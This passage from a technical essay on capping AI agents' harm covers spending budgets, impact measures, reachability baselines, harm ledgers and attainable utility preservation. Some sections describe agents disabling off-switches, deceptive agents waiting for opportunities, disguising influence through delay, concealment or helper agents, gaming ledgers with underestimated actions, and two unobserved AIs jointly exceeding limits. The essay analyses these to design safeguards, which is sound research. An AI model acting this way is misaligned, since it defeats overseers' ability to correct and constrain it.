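Commercial systems offer both enforced and advisory budgets. Avilla describes an enforced cap, while Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget with a running countdown that the model can see. One purpose of the advisory budget is to let the model finish by summarising its findings, where a cutoff might interrupt it in the middle of an action. Interruptions can also be unsafe, since a half-finished change to a database may be worse than a completed change or none at all. Designers can set the advisory budget below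 the enforced one to give the agent room to finish safely, but they can't assume it will finish in time. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs exhausted their budgets before the agent declared its task complete.

### Budgets designed to control cost

Most of these budgets exist to prevent large bills. Khan collected 63 confirmed incidents of AI agents overspending, from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026, each backed by a quoted public report. The incidents show that the problem recurs, but not how common it is, because Khan looked only for cases where something had gone wrong. Jenkins, a chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that his agent had run up a bill of about 1,000 dollars in a weekend. Avilla's reason for capping a session is that without a ceiling "you find out from the invoice."

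In line with this purpose, the experiments measured tokens, cost, accuracy, the quality of the work and whether agents stayed within their budgets. None measured harm to unlisted attributes. A 90 per cent drop in token use doesn't mean a 90 per cent drop in harm, since the remaining 10 per cent could include the most harmful thing the agent does. To measure how budgets affect harm, researchers would have to put things of value within the agent's reach without mentioning them in its task, try different budgets, and record the worst damage at each. Without such tests, designers have little evidence about $h$, even though they have a well-tested way to enforce $B$.

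### Goals that can be satisfied

An agent with a saturating goal still needs a spending cap because, as explained earlier, a little uncertainty can lead it to choose a more sweeping plan. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* works out how far this can go, using the enchanted broomstick from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The broomstick has to fill a cauldron by 1 p.m., and scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by then and 0 otherwise. The goal concerns one cauldron and a limited period, and filling the cauldron beyond 90 per cent adds nothing to the score.

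But the broomstick can't be completely certain that it has succeeded. Its cameras might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong. For a plan $\pi$, its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full enough:

$$E[U \mid \pi] = P(\text{full enough} \mid \pi) < 1.$$

Suppose the broomstick is 99 per cent sure that it has finished its task, and each extra bucket halves its remaining doubt. The probability rises to 99.5 per cent, then 99.75, then 99.875, without ever reaching 100. Each bucket adds less than the one before, but it always adds something. If effort carries no penalty, the broomstick therefore keeps fetching water, and the workshop floods.

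With a cap of 20 buckets, the agent would still use all 20. A penalty of 0.001 points per bucket would stop it after three extra buckets, because the fourth would add only about 0.0006 to the expected score.

Another solution is to let the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success, instead of looking for the plan with the highest expected score. It could then find one, carry it out and stop. Arbital describes this as a bounded task, because there is no endless series of plans that each take more effort to satisfy the rule slightly better.

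However, the rule still permits flooding the workshop, because that would also fill the cauldron with at least 95 per cent probability. It also doesn't restrict what the broomstick does after 1 p.m., and Arbital notes that the broomstick could go on to destroy the world. The agent might also contain an open-ended process, such as one that tries to improve its use of memory as far as possible. The threshold removes one reason for excessive effort but doesn't forbid it. A spending cap does forbid it, and with both in place the agent has less incentive to look for ways around the cap than it would under the cap alone.

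### The energy argument

Some people hope that physics provides a more fundamental cap. Every physical change and every computation requires energy. A person can't demolish a city by hand, because a human body doesn't convert energy fast enough. The argument goes that an AI system can't do great damage either unless it converts a great deal of energy, however capable it is and whatever its goal leaves out. Software can't produce its own energy, and electricity has to reach a particular place through equipment that people can meter and switch off.

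An energy cap limits only the energy an agent draws, and the agent can do damage by releasing energy stored elsewhere. Suppose an agent controls the gates of a dam that holds back 100 million cubic metres of water, which would fall 50 metres if released. A 10-kilowatt motor could open a gate in ten minutes, using less than 2 kilowatt-hours. The falling water would release about 14 million kilowatt-hours, roughly eight million times as much. The harm an agent can do per unit of energy it uses therefore depends on what is stored nearby and how easily the agent can release it.

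The argument works better if the agent has to do the physical work itself. A household robot with weak motors can't throw a heavy object across a room, whatever software it runs. An energy cap also limits how much computing a given machine can do. The essay *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie* recommends this kind of restriction, arguing that people who want only roughly human-level AI could limit the computer it runs on instead of measuring its impact on the world, which is more complicated. But they would have to know how much ability a given computer allows, better software could increase that ability without any change in the hardware, and an AI with roughly human abilities could still open the dam.

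The supply of energy is also hard to control. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* proposes looking for ways to use energy systems to make AI safer, but concedes that people can generate electricity in many places and that data centres can use private sources. A meter on one supply would therefore miss any energy the agent used from another.

The designers could try to close the dam loophole by making the cap cover all the energy the agent causes others to release. They would then have to decide what counts, because energy is never destroyed, only moved or changed in form, and there is no natural point at which the agent has "used" it. If they count only the electricity the agent draws, opening the dam adds almost nothing to the total. If they count all the energy that would have gone elsewhere without the agent, correcting a weather forecast could add an enormous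 amount, because grid operators might respond by running a different power station. That total would have little to do with harm, and to calculate it the designers would need to know what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

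## Caps on change to the world

Opening a dam takes almost no electricity, but it changes a whole valley. Designers can try to cap that change directly. They describe the world with many variables, choose a baseline, measure how far the outcome is from it, and limit that distance.

Suppose an agent schedules deliveries for a town, and its designers track traffic, air pollution and shop sales. Compared with a forecast in which the agent does nothing, traffic is 4 per cent higher, pollution 2 per cent higher and sales 3 per cent higher. If the distance from the forecast is the sum of these changes, the agent has used 9 points of its allowance. The rise in sales counts towards the allowance just as the rise in pollution does, because the measure includes good and bad changes alike.

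Researchers have mostly used such distances as penalties, but designers can cap the same quantities.

### Billions of coarse variables

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI so powerful that even "make paperclips" is a dangerous goal. They subtract a penalty, $\mu R$, from its task score, where $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the task score has an upper limit and $R$ does not, a large enough impact brings a penalty greater than any possible task score.

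Their baseline is a world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a real probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The AI compares the future it expects given $X$ with the future it expects given $\neg X$, using millions or billions of unrelated variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ is the full set of values in a possible world $w$, then

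$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|.$$

The AI only estimates these variables, so nobody has to measure them. Armstrong and Levinstein hope that it couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of them. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to its expected value, so the measure has to stop the AI before it gets that far.

Taken literally, the formula becomes weaker as designers add variables. Suppose the world could end up in any of a billion equally likely combinations of values without the AI, and in any of a different billion with it. No single probability changes by more than one in a billion, so $R$ is tiny, although the two sets of futures have nothing in common. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work. One candidate is total variation, which is half the sum of all the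 differences in probability. It would be 1 here, its highest possible value. But total variation ignores how far apart two states are. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) points out that a small displacement can therefore score the same as a catastrophe.

Naiff and Goel give a version based on the largest expected change in any one variable. A cap on that measure would let every variable change by the full limit at once, so the harm rate would grow in proportion to the number of variables. Capping the sum of the changes avoids this.

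Armstrong and Levinstein's second measure, $R$, is based on how much it would matter to an observer to learn $X$, the fact that the AI had been switched on. They take a large set of utility functions and calculate each one's expected value with and without $X$, alongside various other facts. $R$ is the largest gap between the two values. If one of the functions counts only fish stocks, and learning $X$ lowers the expected stock from 100 to 60, then $R$ is at least 40.

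If the set includes people's true value function, a cap of $B$ on $R$ limits the expected loss of value, relative to the baseline, to $B$, even if designers don't know which function is the true one. But they still need some idea of what people might care about, because if they include every conceivable function, every action will count as a disaster under some function, and the cap will rule out everything.

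Under a third measure, an event is low-impact if nobody could later detect that it happened, like the life of a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record. The less evidence from the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on, the greater the AI's impact.

With all three measures, the designers must choose $\mu$. They could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and then lower it gradually. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million steps might change nothing and the next might take the AI past useful behaviour to dangerous behaviour. Suppose a modest plan scores 12 and uses 10 units of impact, while a sweeping plan scores 1,500 and uses 1,000. If $\mu$ is above 1.5 points per unit, the AI does nothing. If it is any lower, the AI chooses the sweeping plan. No value of $\mu$ makes it choose the modest plan, but a cap of 50 units does. A cap is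 also safer to adjust, because raising it by 10 units can't allow more than 10 extra units of measured impact.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed penalty weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. These guarantees don't by themselves limit the total size of the violations.

### Counting what the agent puts out of reach

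Another approach is to measure how many possibilities the agent closes off. The idea behind it is that serious damage is usually hard to undo. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\text{reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent needs if it follows the policy $\pi$. The discount $\gamma$ is at most 1. If it is exactly 1, only the chance of ever getting there matters. Relative reachability is the average loss of reachability across all states $S$, comparing the current state $s_t$ with the baseline state $s'_t$:

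$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\text{reach}(s'_t; s) - \text{reach}(s_t; s),\, 0\big).$$

Suppose a house contains 100 vases, each either whole or broken, and $\gamma$ is 1. Breaking one vase makes half of all the combinations unreachable, namely those in which that vase is whole, so the distance is 0.5. Breaking a second raises it to 0.75, and breaking $n$ vases gives $1 - 1/2^n$. A cap of 0.9 would let the agent break three vases but not a fourth. The same cap would apply to any 100 things that the agent could destroy but not restore, even if nobody had said which of them mattered, provided that the description of the world included them.

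But the measure is far from proportional to harm. Breaking all 100 vases gets a score just under 1, which is less than twice the score for breaking one. Breaking a vase, wiping out a species and cracking an egg for an omelette would all use the same share of the allowance.

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. They tuned the penalty weight for each version and averaged scores over 20 runs, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In one world, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good, while a slightly longer route left it recoverable. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route and scored close to 1. With a simpler measure that considers only whether the agent can return to the baseline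 state, it scored 0, because neither route allowed an exact return and both received the maximum penalty. A measure based on attainable utility worked as well as relative reachability.

The exact calculation isn't practical outside such small worlds because it compares every pair of states, and 100 vases alone give about $10^{30}$ states. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of representative states, but then the protection depends on which states the designers choose. The experiments also used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing.

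### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. In a second gridworld, a conveyor belt carried a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer ate the sushi, the starting state could not be restored, so agents with the relative reachability penalty took the plate off the belt. They scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, this problem goes away, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this baseline can lead the agent to undo a rescue. In a third gridworld, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase that was about to fall off a conveyor belt. In the baseline world the vase breaks, so the rescue counts as a change. With discounted relative reachability, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward, and put the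 vase back on. The undiscounted version didn't do this when it counted only losses of reachability, because lifting a vase is reversible and so drew no penalty.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent receives a penalty for each change once and gains nothing by reversing it later. This baseline avoided both failures in the tests, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses it for the same reasons.

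This baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate the future with the action and the future without it, with the agent doing nothing more in either. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe a problem with this in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. Their example is an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. In the simulated future the door stays open and the wind knocks over a vase, so the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Closing the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty.

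| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent started | Stops changes made by other people |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Reverses the good effects of the task |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Gives no reason to put right its own earlier actions |

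Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent compares its plan with doing nothing over a short period. The agent would then have a reason to close a door it had just opened, but not to reverse a change from years ago that people had come to rely on.

Doing nothing can also be a dangerous baseline. If a self-driving car on a winding road skips an action, it crashes. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the spill is compared with a wreck. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, a 2020 paper on side effects, argues that a baseline only has to represent what happens by default, so that effects the agent didn't cause are left out. Lindner and colleagues want the baseline to be safe as well. For a total cap, their argument is stronger, because the cap limits how much worse things can be than the baseline. If the baseline is a crash, the agent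 can crash the car without using any of its allowance.

Baselines can also go out of date. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* compares people who receive an AI's advice with the same people acting alone. But people who rely on advice lose some of their skill, so a baseline recorded at the start no longer describes how they would manage without the advice.

### Saturation and chaos

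Every act slightly moves every particle its effects can reach. Arbital gives the example of a twitching thumb, whose gravitational effects eventually reach the other side of the galaxy. If impact means the number of particles affected, all actions have the same maximum impact. An agent penalized for impact would then behave as if it had no penalty, since the penalty would be the same whatever it did. An agent with a cap on impact would be unable to do anything, which would make it useless, but safe wherever doing nothing is safe.

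Arbital adds that the failure may appear late. During training, an AI might have a simple model of the world in which most actions affect only a few things. If it later learned that every action affects everything, its impact measure would stop distinguishing between actions just as the AI became dangerous.

The usual way to keep tiny physical changes from counting as impact is to measure coarse variables, such as the closing numbers on the Shanghai stock exchange, which a few displaced atoms don't alter. But coarse variables can track size rather than importance. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing every human being is trivial by comparison. The variables therefore have to reflect, at least roughly, what people care about.

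Chaotic systems are harder to handle because they can hide deliberate harm. Almost anything an agent does will change next year's weather, including where storms form. If the agent deliberately steers a hurricane toward a target, a measure that compares one exact future with another will barely differ from its value had the agent changed the weather by accident.

The best reply is to compare probabilities. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. This shouldn't count as high impact, because many small events could have tipped the result and nobody could have predicted that this one would. Or suppose a city has a 2 per cent chance of a hurricane next September. An agent's ordinary work may affect whether the storm comes, but the chance stays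 at 2 per cent. If the agent steers a storm towards the city, the chance might rise to 90 per cent, and the measure would detect the change. Lindner and colleagues supported this approach in 2021 but knew of no method that had put it into practice.

One concern raised on Arbital is that an agent could release a poison without knowing whom it would hurt. If the poison raised each person's risk of death by 0.001 percentage points in a city of 10 million, no individual's prospects would change much, but the expected number of deaths would rise by 100. A cap on the change in total expected deaths would therefore take the poison into account.

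An agent that is better at prediction can foresee more of the effects of its ordinary actions. More of those effects then count as impact, and a cap on impact may prevent the agent from doing its job. Lindner and colleagues don't recommend making the agent worse at prediction, because it also needs that ability to avoid side effects.

### Cancelling success and freezing the surroundings

An agent that cures cancer and then keeps the death rate constant is acting like the one that put the vase back on the belt. A penalty always gives the agent some reason to do this, but a cap does so only when the agent would otherwise exceed it. If the cure would prevent 10 million deaths a year and the cap lets the annual number change by only 1 million, the agent could release the cure and stay within the cap by causing 9 million other deaths.

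One solution is to count every change as it happens and never subtract it, even if the agent later reverses it. The cure then adds 10 million to the total and the killings add another 9 million, so cancelling the cure's effect brings the agent closer to the cap. However, useful corrections, such as closing a door, also count toward the cap. More seriously, a cap high enough to permit the cure would also permit the agent to cause 10 million deaths instead. Tasks with very large intended effects therefore need an exemption for those effects.

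Armstrong and Levinstein offer one way to write such an exemption. Suppose an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a stock is chosen at random instead. A year later, people announce whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The AI measures its impact by comparing worlds where it was on with worlds where it was off, using only those in which the chosen stock is announced as the best. People get rich in both cases, so the AI has no reason to cancel the gain, but its other effects still count as impact. The method requires that success be reasonably possible without the AI. A random pick's 1 in 1,000 chance is enough, but a cure that nobody else would have found may not meet this condition.

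"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" also describes two AIs aiming a laser at an asteroid. One supplies the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so each AI counts its own impact as low. Both are in fact on, so the laser hits the asteroid and saves the Earth. This works only if neither AI can observe the other. Two agents can therefore each stay within an impact limit while together having an enormous effect.

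Lindner and colleagues suggest exempting any effects that the completed task causes. According to Arbital, this exempts too much. If an AI has to paint every car pink and uses paint made of self-replicating machines, the exemption covers the spread of the paint as well as people noticing the colour. Again, telling these two effects apart depends on values.

The agent might also take drastic steps to keep the final state of the world close to the baseline. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have without it, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything in its expected place.

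Designers can include the agent's steps in the total as well as the result, so that altering a programmer or building a machine counts toward the cap on change even if everything looks normal afterwards. A separate cap on resources would rule out projects on the scale of a galaxy. A hard cap also removes the agent's incentive to keep the world from changing while it is below the limit, but the incentive returns if the agent expects to need more room later. In one of Arbital's examples, the AI uses its first task to set up weather control so that its later tasks will disturb the weather less.

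### How crude the weights can be

Choosing the variables and weights for a total cap can reintroduce the list of values that the cap was meant to replace. But the weights can be much cruder than a full description of what people want.

Let $\Delta_i$ be the change in variable $i$, $w_i$ the weight that designers give it, and $v_i$ the most value that people could lose for each unit of change. If the cap requires $\sum_i w_i|\Delta_i| \le B$, then

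$$\text{loss} \le \sum_i v_i|\Delta_i| \le \left(\max_i \frac{v_i}{w_i}\right)B.$$

The harm rate is therefore the largest ratio of true importance to assigned weight. If every weight is at least a tenth of what it should be, the loss is at most $10B$. Weights that are too high make the agent less useful but don't raise the bound, and Naiff and Goel likewise recommend erring towards overestimating impact.

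A weight of zero gives an attribute no protection unless damage to it also changes something the designers track. Naiff and Goel's example is the moon, which people may not value for its own sake, but whose disappearance would affect much that they do value. Tracking such unrelated variables can therefore protect unlisted attributes. If destroying one unit of an unlisted attribute always moves the tracked total by at least $m$, and people lose $v$ when that unit is destroyed, the harm rate for that attribute is at most $v/m$. But an agent that secretly copied a private record might not move the total, in which case this bound would not apply.

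Lindner and colleagues illustrate the danger of bad weights with a chemical plant, where a penalty on the total mass of waste treats oxygen and toxic waste alike. Suppose one reaction produces 1 kilogram of toxic waste per tonne of product, and another produces 5 kilograms of oxygen per tonne. With a cap of 1,000 kilograms, the agent chooses the toxic reaction because it can then make 1,000 tonnes instead of 200. If each kilogram of toxic waste counts as 10, the toxic reaction permits only 100 tonnes, so the agent chooses the oxygen reaction. Any weight above 5 leads to the same choice. Even with equal weights, the cap limits the toxic waste to 1,000 kilograms.

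A measure that ignores whether changes are good also discourages useful accidents, such as an agent finding a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. But such a measure may be easier to agree on. Naiff and Goel argue that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event. If people disagree about how big a change is, designers can use the highest estimate.

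*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades software agents' actions by whether the system can reverse them, whether they affect anyone besides the user, and whether they give someone new access or powers. The paper uses these grades to measure severity, but they could also serve as rough weights for a cap.

### Ledgers of expected and irreversible harm

Software agents are easier to measure than agents in the physical world, because they act through calls to software tools, and a system can assess each call before it runs. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those the agent can exactly undo, those it can only compensate for, and those that are permanent. Once the agent has taken an action of the last two kinds, better planning can't fully reverse it. If 20 per cent of the steps in a task are of these kinds, a run of 50 steps will include 10 of them on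 average.

*POLAR* (2026) turns similar distinctions into scores. An action can keep a full reversibility score if an available action would undo it. The score falls if compensation still leaves a loss, and it is zero if the effect is irreversible or external. The system combines a hard gate with a running total of losses. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) keeps such a total across a fleet of agents.

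In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) assigns each action a toll, as an insurer might set a premium. The toll is the difference in risk between the action and a safe default that a contract fixes in advance. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval. Chen proves that, under stated conditions, an irreversible action always has a positive toll if it could cause a loss that nothing later can make good. Actions that reduce risk earn no refund.

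The penalty for an action can also depend on the agent's running total, so that splitting the action into parts doesn't reduce the penalty. Suppose the total penalty, in points, is the square of the dollars spent. A single payment of $100 adds 10,000 points. Ten payments of $10 would add only 1,000 points if the system penalized each separately, but they add 10,000 if it penalizes each by the amount it raises the total penalty. This works only for payments that count towards the same running total, so designers have to prevent an agent from starting a new total under another account.

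In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) state exactly what such a ledger can guarantee. For each tool call $t$, let $F_t$ be 1 if the call is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $c_t$ be the harm that a wrong call would do. The system estimates the expected harm as $\bar r_t$. It runs the call directly ($D_t = 1$) only if adding $\bar r_t$ to the ledger keeps the total within a budget $B$, as with the running total in *Bounded Agents*.

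Let $G_t$ be everything the system knows when it decides about call $t$. Suppose every estimate for a call it runs is a true upper bound, so that $\mathbb{E}[c_tF_t \mid G_t] \le \bar r_t$. Because $G_t$ already settles whether the call runs, we can take the expected harm of each call at the moment of decision and then add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t c_t F_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t\,\mathbb{E}[c_tF_t \mid G_t]\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t D_t \bar r_t\Big] \le B.$$

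The result holds even if the calls aren't independent, but it limits only the average harm, and a single run can do much more. If the average is at most 0.08, the chance of a run doing 0.8 or more could still be as high as 10 per cent.

The condition is hard to meet because an estimate that is right on average will still be too low about half the time, so it isn't an upper bound. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation of 20-action runs, the estimate was too low for 54 per cent of the calls that the system ran directly. Most of the errors cancelled out, and harm from those calls exceeded a budget of 0.08 by only 2 per cent. But calls that the system checked or sent for approval caused another 0.086 of harm, which the ledger didn't count, so total harm was about twice the budget.

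The errors might not cancel if the agent chooses its actions with the ledger in mind. Suppose every available action has a true expected harm of 0.01, but the estimates range from 0.005 to 0.015. An agent that picks the actions with the lowest estimates can take 16 of them on a budget of 0.08, for a total expected harm of 0.16. Chen's guarantee has the same weakness. It requires all the estimates to be high enough at once, with some chosen probability, and standard ways of setting the safety margin can fail when the agent's choices depend on the estimates.

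In the simulation, the budget also raised the share of runs with a seriously harmful error from 7.02 to 11.82 per cent with the same amount of computing. This happened because once the ledger was full, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the run. Zhang and colleagues left the ledger out of their default design. They assumed how effective each kind of check was instead of measuring it, so the result might differ in practice.

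*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a different drawback in a test with language models. The agents did favours for one another, some of which harmed a team that wasn't present. A penalty that explicitly named this harm reduced it from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent of the favours designed as traps, but the agents also granted fewer favours, down from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

A ledger can also depend on a list. *CASEL* estimates harm from facts about each tool, such as whether it can change records, how sensitive the data are and how much money it moves. If an action damages something that none of these facts reflect, the estimate will be too low, and the guarantee will fail for the unlisted attributes it was supposed to protect. Designers could set a minimum charge for any external effect that the agent can't undo, however unimportant it seems, but the charge would have to be high enough to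 cover harms they hadn't thought of.

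## Caps on influence, and goals that stop rewarding more of it

Money, computing power, allies and access to systems help with almost any goal. An agent that ranks posts to raise revenue might try to control more of the servers or the advertising market, even if it has no wish to harm the community's well-being. That would leave less for people who wanted those things for other purposes. The argument for capping influence is that an agent that gains only a little power is less able to harm any attribute, listed or not.

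Some AI safety researchers go further and conjecture that when a badly chosen goal leads to catastrophe, it usually does so because the best way to pursue the goal involves seizing power. If they are right, an agent that gains little power won't cause a catastrophe, whatever its goal leaves out. The conjecture doesn't cover every harm. An assistant scored on how rarely its patient falls ill could get a perfect score by killing the patient, without gaining any extra power. Defenders accept such cases because by "catastrophe" they mean a disaster for humanity as a whole.

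### Measuring influence

Alex Turner proposed the best-known measure of influence, attainable utility preservation, in 2018. It compares how well the agent could achieve various goals after an action with how well it could achieve them after doing nothing. The most money the agent could earn over the next year is an attainable utility, but its bank balance is not.

Let $Q_i(a)$ be the agent's attainable utility for goal $i$ after action $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $Q_i(\varnothing)$ be the same quantity after doing nothing. With $n$ goals of equal weight, the measured influence of the action is

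$$D(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing)\right|.$$

The measure counts losses as well as gains. If the agent puts all its money into one project, it can no longer pursue others. If it builds a factory or improves its own software, it can pursue most goals better. Turner showed that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve at least one other. So if the range of goals is wide enough, the measure counts some change for every useful action, though the proof sets no minimum for its size.

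The goals don't have to be ones that people hold. The original version covers every goal that a computer program could score, and gives simpler goals more weight. A real system would use a small selection, perhaps chosen at random. Designers therefore don't have to choose which features of the world matter, whereas distance-based measures require this choice. Rearranging stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but it would hardly affect what the agent could do next.

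### From a penalty to a budget

A change of 0.03 in average attainable utility means little to most people. Turner's solution was to compare each action with a small reference action, such as using a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. If $I$ is the measured influence of making the paperclip and $N$ is the number of such units in the budget, the agent maximises

$$R - \frac{1}{N I}\sum_t D(a_t),$$

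where $R$ is its task score, between 0 and 1.

This penalty limits the total as a cap would. An agent that does nothing incurs no penalty and scores at least 0. A plan that uses more than $N$ units has a penalty above 1, so it scores below 0 even with a perfect task score, and the agent will never choose it.

The agent also has to count the influence it has already used. Suppose it expects pressing a button to earn half a point and incur an influence penalty of a tenth of a point. If the button keeps failing and the agent ignores past penalties, it might keep pressing indefinitely. In the 2018 design, past penalties count against every further plan until a long period ends, perhaps a century, when the count resets to zero.

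As an example of how the budget works, a robot can either paint the tile beside it or go through a one-way door into a closet. The four goals in the measure are a painted tile, an unpainted tile, being in the closet and being outside it. If the robot does nothing, it can still achieve any one of them, so each attainable utility is 1. Painting the tile rules out only the unpainted tile, so its measured influence is 0.25. Entering the closet rules out both painting the tile and being outside, so its measured influence is 0.5.

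Suppose painting the tile is worth 1 point and the reference action has a measured influence of 0.1. With a budget of one unit, painting scores $1 - 2.5 = -1.5$, and with two units it scores −0.25, so the robot does nothing in either case. With three units, painting scores about 0.17, so the robot paints the tile. It never enters the closet, because that uses influence without earning any points.

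The budget can also stop a robot from disabling its off-switch. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that someone will switch the robot off, after which it could achieve nothing. For any goal it could certainly achieve if left on, its attainable utility is 0.05 if it does nothing and 1 if it disables the switch. Disabling the switch therefore has a measured influence of 0.95, which exceeds the robot's budget of 0.3, so the robot leaves the switch alone. Letting the person switch it off uses none of the budget, because that would probably happen if the robot did nothing.

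### Raising the budget

Nobody can calculate in advance how many units a useful task needs. Turner suggested starting with a very small budget, raising it slowly, and stopping as soon as the agent is useful. Starting small also limits the damage a deceptive agent could do, since such an agent might behave well only until it saw an opportunity. The procedure depends on people's self-restraint, because the agent could always do more with another unit.

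Designers could adjust the budget many times with no effect, and the next adjustment might then lead the agent to a sweeping plan, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty weight. That plan would still use no more than $N$ units.

Early tests used small gridworlds. An agent that planned ahead with a simulator could leave its off-switch alone, but a version that learned by trial and error had trouble because it could not compare the results of waiting more than one step. In 2020, Turner and two co-authors tested agents in SafeLife, which has larger game worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die according to simple rules. They found that preserving the agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal was enough to avoid many side effects. These agents were far simpler than today's language models.

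A more capable agent might find ways to keep its measured influence low while its real influence grew. It could delay the effects of an action until after the counting period, hide a plan so that people didn't react to it, or leave the power with a helper agent. One proposed defence rejects any action that doesn't advance the agent's own goal more than doing nothing would. A step taken only to disguise influence should fail this test. But if a single "action" can be as broad as going to the shops, it could combine useful work with the disguise and still pass.

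The proof that the agent stays within its budget of $N$ units also applies only if the agent maximises the adjusted score. Training an agent with that score as its reward shapes its behaviour, but doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the score as a goal.

### Whose options the measure protects

The formula measures the agent's options, although it is meant to protect people's. An increase in the agent's options often reduces everyone else's, as when the agent takes control of a power station. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a family's photographs, the family loses something irreplaceable while the agent's options hardly change, so the harm is very large relative to the measured influence.

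Adding more goals doesn't necessarily help. If the measure averages over 1,000 goals and one of them is keeping the photographs, deleting the photographs raises the average by at most 0.001 if no other goal is affected. In the version that covers every computable goal, anything as complicated as human values has almost no weight. The method relies on power being useful for so many goals, simple or complicated, that a large gain in power will affect most of them. It therefore protects well against seizures of power but poorly against harms that leave the agent's power unchanged.

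Counting losses of power as well as gains helps in some cases. The assistant that kills its patient would probably be shut down, leaving it with no options. The killing therefore uses much of the budget if the measure counts losses, but may use none if it counts only gains. This protection depends on people finding out about the killing and responding.

The agent can also increase someone else's power. Suppose it invents a much better solar cell, which makes its owner rich at the expense of competitors. The agent's own options may not change much, so the formula may not count the owner's gain. If the formula did count that gain, the agent might be unable to do anything valuable in a competitive market.

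Turner's reply to the worry about usefulness is that the limit is a trade-off, not a hard cap. The agent weighs its task score against the power it gains, so it can accept a small gain in power when the task calls for one. An agent that makes paperclips could read a book on manufacturing to make its process a little more efficient, even though knowledge is a kind of power, but it would avoid building many factories or copying itself. This is a good answer for modest tasks, but it doesn't address the difference between the agent's options and ours. It also weakens the guarantee, because a trade-off limits the agent's total power only if the task score is bounded and the penalty is high enough.

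### Replacing the agent's options with overseers' scores

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of Turner's penalty but changes what it measures. Instead of calculating attainable utilities, which is impractical for a language model, it asks a group of overseers to score each possible action. The overseers can be smaller models or simple safety checks. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action:

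$$\Delta(a) = \sum_i |q_i(a) - q_i(a_0)|.$$

The overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do. But the penalty now depends on what they notice, so it no longer measures influence specifically.

The system chooses the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda_t\Delta(a)$, where $U$ is the agent's own score. After each decision it observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the penalty weight:

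$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the average loss the designers will accept, and $\eta$ controls how fast the weight changes. A harmful action raises the weight, and a run of safe ones gradually lowers it.

Adding up these adjustments over $T$ decisions shows why the average loss approaches the target:

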